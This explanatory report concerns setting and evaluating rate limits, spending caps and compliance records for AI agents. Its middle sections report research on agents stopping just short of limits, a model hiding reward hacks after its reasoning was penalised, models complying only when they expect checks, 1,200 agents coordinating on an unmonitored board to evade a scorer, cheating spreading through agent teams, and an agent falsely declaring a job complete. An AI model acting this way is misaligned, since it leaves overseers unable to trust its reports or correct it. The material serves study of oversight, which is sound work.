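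A limit of 1,000 would reduce the false alarms to about one. But a loop sending 2,000 requests an hour would take 30 minutes to reach it instead of 15, and a slower loop sending 700 would never reach it. The choice depends on how much damage a loop can do in the extra 15 minutes and whether slow loops are likely.

For a budget of text tokens, Anthropic's *Task budgets* similarly recommends running representative tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each uses, and starting at the 99th percentile. The owner should first remove known runaway tasks from the sample. If 20 of 1,000 sampled tasks were loops, the 99th percentile would fall on a loop, and a limit set there would miss about half of them.

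AWS instead suggests a warning at two standard deviations above the average and a critical alert at three. On a bell curve, only about 0.1% of ordinary cases would exceed the critical level, but request counts are usually skewed. In the invented example, the critical level is about 330 requests, and roughly 2% of ordinary tasks exceed it. AWS also suggests a starting limit for tool calls of three times the usual rate, which in the example would be about 200 requests and would flag 5% of ordinary tasks. AWS cites no data for these settings, so an owner should check them against recorded tasks before using them.

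### Limits for each type of task

The eight false alarms at a limit of 500 may all come from one type of work. Suppose 20 of the ordinary tasks are bulk imports, which typically send about 450 requests an hour, and 400 are customer questions, which rarely send more than 30. The limit would flag 8 of the 20 imports, so the reviewer would soon ignore alerts about imports. A customer question stuck in a slow loop could send 300 requests an hour, ten times the usual maximum, without triggering an alert.

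Separate limits fix both problems. With a limit of 60 for customer questions and 1,500 for imports, the stuck question raises an alert, but almost none of the imports do. AWS lets customers set separate limits by caller, tool or receiving service, and Anthropic lets them set lower limits for each workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. An owner can limit each task type separately by giving it its own workspace or caller identity.

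Splitting the data leaves fewer records in each group. Twenty imports are too few to estimate a 99th percentile, so the owner may need to use several months of records or set a rough limit well above the busiest import so far.

### A warning level below a stop level

An owner can set two levels for request rates, as with the $50 alert and the $5,000 cap on spending. For instance, the owner could set a warning at 500 requests an hour and a stop at 1,500. The stop would end every runaway loop in the example but interrupt almost no ordinary tasks. OpenAI advises setting spending alerts low enough to leave time to investigate or raise the limit.

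A loop sending 2,000 requests an hour would reach the warning after 15 minutes and the stop after 45, which leaves a person half an hour to respond. Some loops are much faster. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted value and made over 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. At that pace, it would have passed the warning at 500 calls within two minutes and the stop at 1,500 within six. Nobody would reliably respond in the four minutes between them, so the stop has to work without human intervention. The agent would have spent about $5,000 by the time it was stopped, and an owner who couldn't afford that would need a lower stop.

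AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents as they approach a daily budget and cutting off individual runaway sessions. Slowing keeps useful work going, but it hides demand near the limit, where a warning would be most informative. AWS advises customers to track both slowdowns and cutoffs, but the owner would also need the rate at which agents would have run without the slowdown. A rejection count can also trigger a stop, as in Claude Code's rule of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

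### Spending caps in practice

A rate limit can't catch an agent that makes a few expensive requests. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent that rented five large servers in May 2026 for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, though AWS later reduced it to $1,894. Renting a server takes very few requests, so the owner needed a spending cap.

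Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a spending cap on a single session of an agent that the company hosts, while other caps cover a whole month.

| Cap | What it covers | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, monthly | All of a customer's use, at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 by tier | Requests fail until the next month or a higher limit |
| Anthropic, session | One session, priced at list rates | The session pauses and can resume if the owner raises the cap |
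| OpenAI, hard limit | A month's use by an organisation or project | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud, spend cap | A month's use of one service in one project | New requests fail, but storage and running servers still cost money |

A session cap is better than a monthly cap for judging an agent, because the owner knows which task reached it. A monthly total combines hundreds of tasks, so one $300 mistake can go unnoticed.

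Many of these controls are new. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five launches by major vendors between June and August 2026. OpenAI removed its hard limits earlier in the year and restored them in July, so a customer's spring and autumn results may fall under different rules. Little public information is available on what a task should cost. In its advice on setting a limit for a pilot, Anthropic says it has no published guidance on cost per task and suggests starting with an amount the customer is comfortable with, then adjusting it after watching usage.

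### What happens when agents reach a budget

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), the largest collection of cases, documents 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, drawn from public reports about agent software. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days, and a user of another product lost about $2,150. Retry loops were the most common cause in the wider catalogue, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries, although two raters agreed only moderately on the causes. Khan found the cases partly by searching for words such as "runaway" and "budget", so they show that overruns recur but can't be used to estimate how often.

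Khan also tested several kinds of limit against a cap of about half a cent. Spending exceeded the cap by up to 1,395% under step limits, because some steps cost much more than others. Tools that checked spending after each call allowed one call too many. Khan's own tool reserves an estimated cost before each call and never exceeded the cap. But its default estimate is four to six times the real cost, so it may refuse a call that the remaining money would have covered.

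*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could finish large jobs on a fixed token budget. Ten models had to process millions of items, such as product listings, with 5 million tokens. That was far too few to send every item to the model, so the agents had to build a method that used fewer tokens. They could check their remaining budget at any time. Twenty-one of the 60 runs ended because they exhausted the budget, and 8 of those had produced no results file.

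The researchers then repeated the 21 runs without the cutoff. On detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93 and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.50 to 0.80. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for extracting product details more than doubled, but its score for judging search results was still only about half what the model achieves when it answers each item separately. Reaching the budget was therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's method was good, although with only two runs per model and task, some of the change may be luck.

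Finishing within the budget was also a poor guide to whether the agent had completed the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read the first 49 lines of a file with millions of entries, answered only those, and declared the job complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Judged by token use alone, the run would have looked very efficient.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested a single budget, and Khan's catalogue contains only failures. Neither measures how well different limits separate careful agents from careless ones in ordinary work, so owners have to estimate that from their own records.

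### Signs of a bad setting

If the limit rejects requests from ordinary tasks every day, it is probably too tight, like the limit of 50 in the example. The owner should first check whether retries or a bucket too small for normal bursts are causing the rejections.

Routine requests for increases suggest the same thing, because if the owner always agrees, the limit only adds a delay. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an automatic version, in which an agent's prepaid account charged its owner's card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero, so running out never stopped the agent or prompted anyone to look. Exceptions can also outlast their purpose. When a customer manually lifts a Google Cloud spend cap, it doesn't trigger again that month unless the customer raises the amount, so the rest of the month provides no information about compliance.

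When work is split across accounts or sessions, each part can stay under the limit while the total grows. Docker, which makes software for running agents, gives each new session a fresh budget. Anthropic applies the budget for a recurring job to each run separately, so 50 runs at $19 each would comply with a $20 cap but cost $950 in total. The split may be innocent, since many jobs run on a schedule, but the owner should total spending by job as well as by session. Agents that share a budget can also overspend it if each checks the balance before the others' spending registers. In Khan's test of this fault, all 30 runs went over the cap, and none did when the program made the agents take turns.

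Like the $5,000 spending cap, a limit that agents have not come near in months may be useful as a stop, but staying under it may be poor evidence that they are careful. Anthropic charts each hour's peak use of text tokens against the limit and reports the remaining allowance with each response, so the owner can see how close the agents came. If the agents made 300 requests in their busiest hour and the limit is 5,000, the owner can replay the recorded requests against lower limits and add a warning level that some tasks would plausibly cross.

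## When the agent knows the limit or is trained against it

The calculations so far assume that agents behave the same way wherever the limit is set. But an agent that knows its limit may adjust to it, and training a model against a measurement can change what the measurement shows. In both cases, compliance can become more common without the agents becoming more careful.

### Stopping just short of the limit

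In the earlier example of agents with monthly spending scores, careful agents average 0, careless ones average 2, one agent in ten is careless and the limit is 1. Of 1,000 agents, 143 careful and 84 careless ones cross the limit if none of them adjust their spending to it. Suppose the agents can see the limit, and some of the 84 careless agents waste money until they get close to it and then stop. The careful agents carry on as before.

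| Share of the 84 that stop short | Careless agents that comply | Probability of carelessness after compliance | Probability of carelessness after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 100 | 2% | 37% |
| Half | 58 of 100 | 7% | 23% |
| Four fifths | 83 of 100 | 10% | 11% |
| All | 100 of 100 | 12% | 0% |

If half of the careless agents stop short of the limit, the average information from one result falls from 0.142 bits to 0.024. If about four fifths do, careless agents comply as often as careful ones, so compliance doesn't help tell them apart. If all of them do, compliance is weak evidence of carelessness, because the only agents still crossing the limit are careful ones that had an expensive month. The owner would see violations fall from 227 to 143 and could easily conclude that the agents had improved.

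Some agents may really improve. An agent that reports a failing step because its budget is running low has done what the owner wanted. But a compliance record doesn't distinguish that agent from one that wasted its whole budget without exceeding the limit.

### Committing to a harsher or softer standard

An evaluator who expects this kind of adjustment can allow for it when choosing the limit. In *Testing under Information Manipulation*, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun analyse a manager who announces a passing score and hires every candidate who reaches it. All candidates, fit or unfit, want the job and can raise their likely score by preparing, which takes effort. Preparation makes fit candidates easier to recognise but also helps unfit ones look fit.

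Hiring an unfit candidate is as bad as rejecting a fit one, so the manager wants to minimise

(share of fit candidates rejected) − κ × (share of unfit candidates rejected),

where κ is the odds, before the test, that a candidate is unfit. Once the candidates have prepared, the best passing score is the one where the density of fit candidates is κ times the density of unfit ones. This is the same kind of rule as the one for choosing a limit by cost.

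If the manager commits to a passing score in advance, that score also affects how much candidates prepare. Moving it slightly from the score that looks best after they have prepared would add almost no errors if their preparation stayed the same, so whether the move is worthwhile depends on how it changes their preparation. Raising the score slightly helps if it makes unfit candidates prepare less or fit ones prepare more.

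How much preparation improves a candidate's chance of passing depends on how hard the test is for them. Suppose preparation raises a candidate's average score by one standard deviation. A candidate whose average is exactly at the passing score goes from a 50% chance of passing to 84%. One who is two standard deviations above it goes from 98% to 99.9%, and one who is two below goes from 2% to 16%. If candidates prepare only when it raises their chance of passing by at least 20 percentage points, only the first will prepare. Raising the passing score therefore encourages preparation when the test is easy but discourages it when the test is already hard.

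The table shows how a manager who is fairly sure in advance which kind of candidate to expect should set a passing score different from the one that looks best afterwards.

| Main effect of preparation | Candidate is probably fit | Candidate is probably unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises the unfit | Softer | Harsher |
| Reveals the fit | Harsher | Softer |

The paper uses the US Food and Drug Administration as its example of a soft standard. The agency gives some promising new drugs a "breakthrough" designation on early evidence, and it approved several of them even though later trials showed limited benefit. That fits the top left cell, but it would also fit an agency that was simply too lenient.

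For the spending agents, a softer standard means a looser limit. An owner who is confident that most agents are careful, and mainly worries about careless ones hiding their waste, may do better with a somewhat looser limit than the earlier calculation gives, even though the natural reaction to gaming is to tighten it. The owner also has to keep the looser limit once the scores come in, when a tighter one would look better, because agents who expect a switch will prepare for the tighter limit.

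Few owners know how hard it is for an agent to hide waste, or whether adjustment mostly disguises careless agents or reveals careful ones. The model is therefore more useful as a warning that the right correction can be in either direction than as a way to calculate it. It also differs from the choice between tough and soft reviewers, where the way the product was prepared did not affect the quality of the evidence.

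Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun find that the manager can do better still by asking candidates which type they are and testing only those who say they are fit. Unfit candidates will admit they are unfit only if that leaves them no worse off than trying to pass, so the manager has to give them some chance of being hired. The benefit is that unfit candidates no longer spend effort disguising themselves. A loose parallel for agents is letting them report that a task is going wrong without counting the report as a violation.

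### Training against the measurement

Training can have the same effect on a model that has no information about a limit. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at many tasks and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If they penalise a warning sign of bad behaviour, the model can score better by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it without showing the sign.

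*Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a case of this. In a small training run, a penalty meant for reward hacks, which earn a high score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

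Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

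If there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement.

The reasoning also became weaker evidence of whether an attempt was a hack during training. If honest attempts never mention hacking, reasoning that didn't mention it cut the odds of a hack about ninefold at the start (1 / 0.112) but less than threefold by the end (1 / 0.364).

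Penalising the reasoning can still help up to a point. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI experiment in which adding a monitor of the agent's reasoning to the reward improved behaviour under low optimisation pressure. Under high pressure, the agent kept hacking the reward, and its reasoning no longer revealed it.

### Complying when someone is watching

A model may also follow a rule only when it expects someone to check. In a transcript published by Apollo Research, a model was told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It reasoned that someone could inspect its tool calls and concluded that it had "better abide" by the rule. The model would appear compliant in the log, but its reason for complying would not apply if it thought nobody could check.

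Baum and colleagues argue that training cannot rule this out. They imagine two email agents with a rule against disclosing private messages. One always keeps the rule. The other keeps it while its emails are under review, but at other times forwards private messages when that would rescue a stalled negotiation. Training can only use behaviour that someone scores, and the two agents behave identically whenever they are scored. They get the same scores and corrections, so no amount of such training separates them.

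This matters in practice if we assume that agents do some work that nobody scores and can tell better than chance when they aren't being scored. According to the paper, hidden tests don't solve the problem for training, because behaviour on a hidden test becomes scored as soon as developers train on that test. The same applies to a detector that reads the model's internal activity.

The paper's second claim is that repeated rounds of training select for passing detection. In each round, developers find failures, train them away and release the model again, which leaves the failures nobody caught. A model may still comply everywhere. Baum and colleagues take no position on how likely that is, and say only that scored behaviour can't establish that a model does.

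**How well models recognise tests.** *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The study did not measure whether models use this ability unprompted.

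How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test, because one can fall while the other rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK government tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. From the first model to the second, the share of tests that the model recognised when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

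It is less clear how much behaviour changes. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had affected a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no indication of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse.

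In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task to state that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, and come from a single test environment, chosen because an earlier experiment had shown a telling change there.

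OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered it.

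This is good evidence against the simple prediction that models behave better whenever someone watches. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim in *Norms at a Price*, because the models' behaviour still depended on what they thought the evaluators wanted. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work.

Evidence that training causes the dependence is also mixed. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which, as reinforcement learning went on, OpenAI's o3 came to favour what its grader preferred. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain such differences.

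**Random review of real work.** The best reply to *Norms at a Price* is to measure behaviour that the agent had no reason to think special. Suppose the owner logs all of an agent's work and, weeks later, picks 1% of the tasks at random for review. The agent can't tell which tasks the owner will pick, so it can't behave better in just those, and the sample represents the rest. The review can also detect harms that are too small to notice otherwise or that nobody has traced to the agent. *Norms at a Price* objects that monitoring after release misses such harms, which is true of incident reports.

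The reply works only if the logs are complete and the reviewers can recognise a violation. Baum and colleagues report that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through an unmonitored message board, partly to evade the scorer. Random review also misses rare events. If an agent breaks a rule in one task in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including a violation.

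### What the countermeasures cost

An owner who records scores can check whether unusually many agents finish just under the limit. In the spending example, this could happen if half of the 84 would-be violators stopped at scores between 0.9 and 1.0.

| Score | Agents if nobody adjusts | Agents if half of the 84 stop short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 25 | 67 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 23 | 22 |

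About two thirds of the agents in the crowded band are careless, compared with 9% if nobody adjusts. The check takes almost no effort and requires no secrecy. But with 50 agents instead of 1,000, the count in that band would rise only from about one to three, which could easily happen by chance. Careful agents may also trim a task to fit its budget, so a pile-up justifies reviewing those agents but doesn't prove that any of them is careless. Careless agents that stop at scattered points well below the limit won't create a pile-up.

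The owner could draw each agent's limit at random every month from 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If agents don't change their behaviour, this reduces accuracy only slightly, raising the false alarm rate from 15.9% to 17.8% and lowering the hit rate from 84.1% to 82.2%. An agent that always stops just below 1 would cross its limit in one month out of three on average, and would have a 70% chance of crossing it at least once in three months. The drawback is that two agents with the same score can get different results.

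**Not disclosing the limit.** Secrecy suits an unenforced alert better than an enforced cap, because an agent that doesn't know its cap can't plan around it and may run out of money halfway through a task. The agent also tends to learn the limit over time, since every visible reaction by the owner reveals something about where it is. Besides preventing gaming, secrecy can lead people to divide their effort more evenly between tasks, according to research on "opaque" contracts cited by Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun.

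The objection to secret limits is that it is unfair to hold anyone to a rule they couldn't have known. With AI agents, the unfairness falls mainly on people, such as an employee whose agent loses its permissions or a customer whose task stops without explanation. They can't avoid the violation or easily argue that the limit was wrong.

That objection is strong when crossing the limit brings a penalty, but much weaker when it only prompts a review of the task. A reasonable compromise is for the owner to publish what they measure and what happens after a violation, keep only the exact alert level private, and disclose it to anyone whose work it affects. Better still, the owner can publish the limit and keep secret only which tasks will be reviewed, as tax authorities publish their rules but not their list of audits.

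A developer can reserve some measurements for checking a model and never reward or penalise the model for them. The developer may then see a problem in the model's reasoning but have to avoid training on that signal, even though such training might help at first. Reserved measurements also become less reliable when they are used repeatedly to choose between models. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best result on the reserved measurements, that result will overstate the model's performance, even though no version was trained on them. An owner who rewrites an agent's instructions after every alert until the alerts stop has the same problem on a smaller scale, and needs a fresh set of tasks to find out whether the agent has improved.

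Baum and colleagues favour making violations impossible when someone can state the rule exactly. For example, an agent that is blocked from sending private messages can't send them even if it thinks no one is watching. They warn against using another trained model as the guard, because the agent could learn to anticipate it. Like every enforced limit, a block removes most of the evidence about how the agent would behave without it.

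## Judging a record of compliance and updating the limit

Suppose an agent that looks after a customer database may delete at most 100 records in one action. Nothing blocks a larger deletion, so any violation would appear in the log, and the company can restore deleted records from a backup. After three months, the log contains 10,000 actions and no violations. The owner wants to know how often the agent might still break the limit and whether to raise it.

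### What a run without violations proves

If the agent breaks the limit with probability p on each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of n actions without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives such a record a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* explained to doctors. An agent whose true rate was above 3/n would produce a record with no violations less than 5% of the time, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n.

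Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. If none of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by this rule.

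For the database agent, the rule gives a bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But in most of those actions the agent was looking up an address or correcting a spelling, and had no reason to delete anything. The limit was binding in only 60 actions, such as a clean-up in which deleting 400 duplicates at once would have finished the job sooner. A careless agent would also have complied in the other 9,940. If we count only the 60 actions that meet the four conditions for informative compliance, the bound is 3/60, or about 5%.

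The 0.03% bound on violations per action still holds as long as the mix of work stays the same. If the company starts a big clean-up of its records, the owner needs the 5% figure instead.

Neither figure is a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in later calculations. At a rate of 5%, the owner would expect three violations in the next 60 binding occasions. Treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand gives an expected number of about one, and the Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" starting assumption, gives about 0.5. Because such assumptions give different answers, the paper recommends starting from what is already known, which here could be the records of similar agents.

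### Correlated actions, changes and missed violations

The rule assumes that each occasion is an independent trial. Suppose the 60 occasions came from 12 clean-up jobs, and the agent decided at the start of each job how to delete records and then did the same thing five times. The owner has only 12 trials. Eypasch and colleagues give 3/n only for n above 30, so the owner should use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of jobs, rather than of occasions, with a violation.

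The record also has to come from the same agent. If the owner switched to a new model after the first 40 occasions, only 20 belong to the current one, and even if those are independent, the bound is 14%. New instructions, tools or kinds of work can have the same effect. The older occasions are still somewhat useful as background, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgment.

Finally, the log may miss violations. If the detector misses a share m of them, a violation appears in the log with probability p × (1 − m), so the bound becomes

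3 / (n × (1 − m)).

With 60 occasions and a miss rate (m) of 20%, the bound is 6.3%. The owner can estimate m by inserting known violations and counting how many the detector misses, but a detector that missed 10 of 50 could plausibly have a true miss rate of 33%, which raises the bound to 7.5%. The correction also assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss any violation. If it detects deletions made through the database's own interface but not those made by a script, an agent that always uses scripts will have a clean record no matter what it deletes.

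Sampling the unflagged cases can reveal such gaps. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a program flagged code that seemed to cheat on a test. Language models that didn't know the experimental condition then read every flagged case and a random 10% of the rest. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct, and after Vaid revised the program, at least 99% were. Those percentages don't measure how much cheating the program missed, so the unflagged sample is necessary. The owner of the database agent has only 60 occasions to check and can read them all.

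The rule of three also applies to the detector's false alarms. *The First Positive* considers a medical test that has produced no false positives in 13,000 uses, for a disease that affects one person in 250,000. If the false alarm rate were zero, every positive result would be right, but if it were 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% would be. The clean record is also compatible with a rate three times higher, at which fewer than 2% would be right. So when a detector with no recorded false alarms reports an agent's first violation, the owner should check what happened before taking away the agent's permissions.

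### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need to fail so rarely that no test could last long enough to confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they explain that the earlier paper responded to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

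Software may well be that reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that people often can't demonstrate such reliability even when they can achieve it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that statistical testing can hardly establish such levels.

Agents reach this barrier much sooner. An owner who can tolerate one disastrous deletion in a million binding occasions needs to see three million occasions without one, which would take 12,500 years at 60 a quarter. Simulated cases are faster, but they help only to the extent that the agent treats them like real ones. For such risks, the owner has to rely on how the system is built, for example by giving the agent an account without permission to delete.

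### A record earned alone

A long, accurate record can still be irrelevant to the agent's next job. Vaid gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that only cheating code can pass, and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In these teams, 4% of agents cheated when they saw only honest work in the record, compared with 94% when they saw a cheat that had been accepted.

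Those figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models reacted differently. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases and gpt-5.6-terra in 17%, so an owner would have preferred gpt-4.1 on that evidence. But after one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's cheat.

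A very small change in circumstances can make a bound on the cheating rate useless. In one experiment, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated when the shared record was empty, which puts the rate below 2% by the rule of three. When the record instead showed six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% of agents cheated.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated too. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better where no label had approved the cheat. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

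The rates probably won't carry over to ordinary work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In simulated networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but on a second all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, an owner about to put a well-behaved agent into a team should start a new record for it. The owner can also plant an accepted violation in a sandboxed copy of the team's shared files and see what the agent does. Runs by agents that read each other's work aren't independent trials, so 200 clean runs by one team are weaker evidence than 200 by agents working separately.

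### When to loosen or tighten a limit

An owner might loosen a limit because the agent has earned more freedom or because the limit keeps flagging ordinary work. These reasons need different evidence. Reviewed flags are enough to show that the limit flags too much ordinary work. In the spending case, the alert is too tight once fewer than about one flag in 20 is correct, because reviewing the flags then costs more than it saves.

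To grant more freedom, the owner should first decide what violation rate would be tolerable. If the answer is 1%, the agent needs this many binding occasions to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower:

| Violations in the record | Binding occasions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

At 60 occasions a quarter, the database agent would need 15 months without a violation, so the owner will probably want to add staged tests.

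The owner should keep every violation in the count when deciding whether to loosen the limit. If the owner instead restarts the count after each violation and loosens the limit after 300 clean occasions in a row, an agent that violates the limit 1% of the time will eventually pass by luck, after about 1,900 occasions on average. The owner should also fix the review dates in advance, because checking after every occasion gives a bad agent more chances to pass.

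Even a sufficient record of compliance shows only that the agent keeps to 100 deletions, not how carefully it would choose 1,000 records to delete. The owner can raise the limit to 200, keep an alert at 100, and have someone read the actions that fall between the two before raising the limit again.

Tightening a limit takes less evidence than loosening it. One harmful action that complied with the limit is enough. A new model or a new kind of access also justifies tightening, at least until the agent has built a new record. If the limit rarely constrained the agent, the owner should add a tighter alert and leave the enforced cap unchanged. A limit that tightens after every scare and never loosens will end up like the $5 cap, so each emergency setting should have an expiry date.

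An owner can also loosen a limit when oversight improves, instead of relying on a clean record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes such a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. AI developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. This approach suits models that don't exist yet, because they have no record to judge.

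### Searching for an informative level

Psychophysicists use staircase methods to find the faintest sound a person can hear. They make the sound quieter each time the person hears it and louder each time the person doesn't. The volume soon moves up and down around the level the person hears half the time, so most trials test sounds the person may or may not hear.

Testers can adjust the pressure on an agent in the same way. In a sandbox, a simulated manager sends complaints that tempt the agent to break a rule. After each run in which the agent complies, the testers add a complaint to the next run, and after each violation they remove one. If pressure makes violations more likely and each run starts fresh, the number of complaints settles near the point where the agent breaks the rule half the time.

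Half is far too high a violation rate for an alert on real work, but unequal steps can set a lower target. Suppose the owner lowers the spending alert by $0.10 after every task that stays under it and raises it by $1.90 after every task that crosses it. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of tasks cross, because 0.05 × $1.90 equals 0.95 × $0.10. In the original spending case, 6.5% of tasks crossed $50, so the alert would settle a little above $50. Getting close to that level from $80 would take more than 200 tasks, so the owner might begin with larger steps.

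An owner who has recorded what each task cost can read the 95th percentile from the records instead of running this search. The staircase is useful when the log shows only whether each task crossed the alert level. Its serious weakness is that if waste becomes common, the level rises until only 5% of tasks cross it again, and much of the waste no longer triggers the alert. The owner should run the search over a period that reviewers have checked, then keep the level fixed.

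A staircase finds its level by provoking violations, so it is too risky to use where a single violation would be catastrophic. If the database had no backup, even a 5% target would be reckless. The owner could instead run the search on a copy, or keep an enforced cap at a harmless number of deletions and search for a warning level below it. Frequent warnings would show that the agent often works close to the cap.

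### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

A limit can stop being informative even if no one changes it. If the price of running the model halves, an ordinary $20 task costs $10 and a wasteful $90 task costs $45. Neither triggers the $50 alert, and the owner may mistake the lack of alerts for an improvement.

Something similar has happened to a legal limit. California's SB 53 regulates developers of "frontier models". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the most duties under the law. The definition is meant to identify the most advanced models, so staying below 10²⁶ operations should suggest that a model is less advanced.

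That inference is now weak. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records. The count includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it is comparable with the law's count. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because its remaining models may have exceeded that amount. But the National Law Review explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a model below the threshold isn't a frontier model.

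The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that more efficient training could put riskier models under the threshold. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish now says that more efficient training has left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the figure above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to bring in more Claude models than rivals' models, so the recommendation isn't obviously self-serving.

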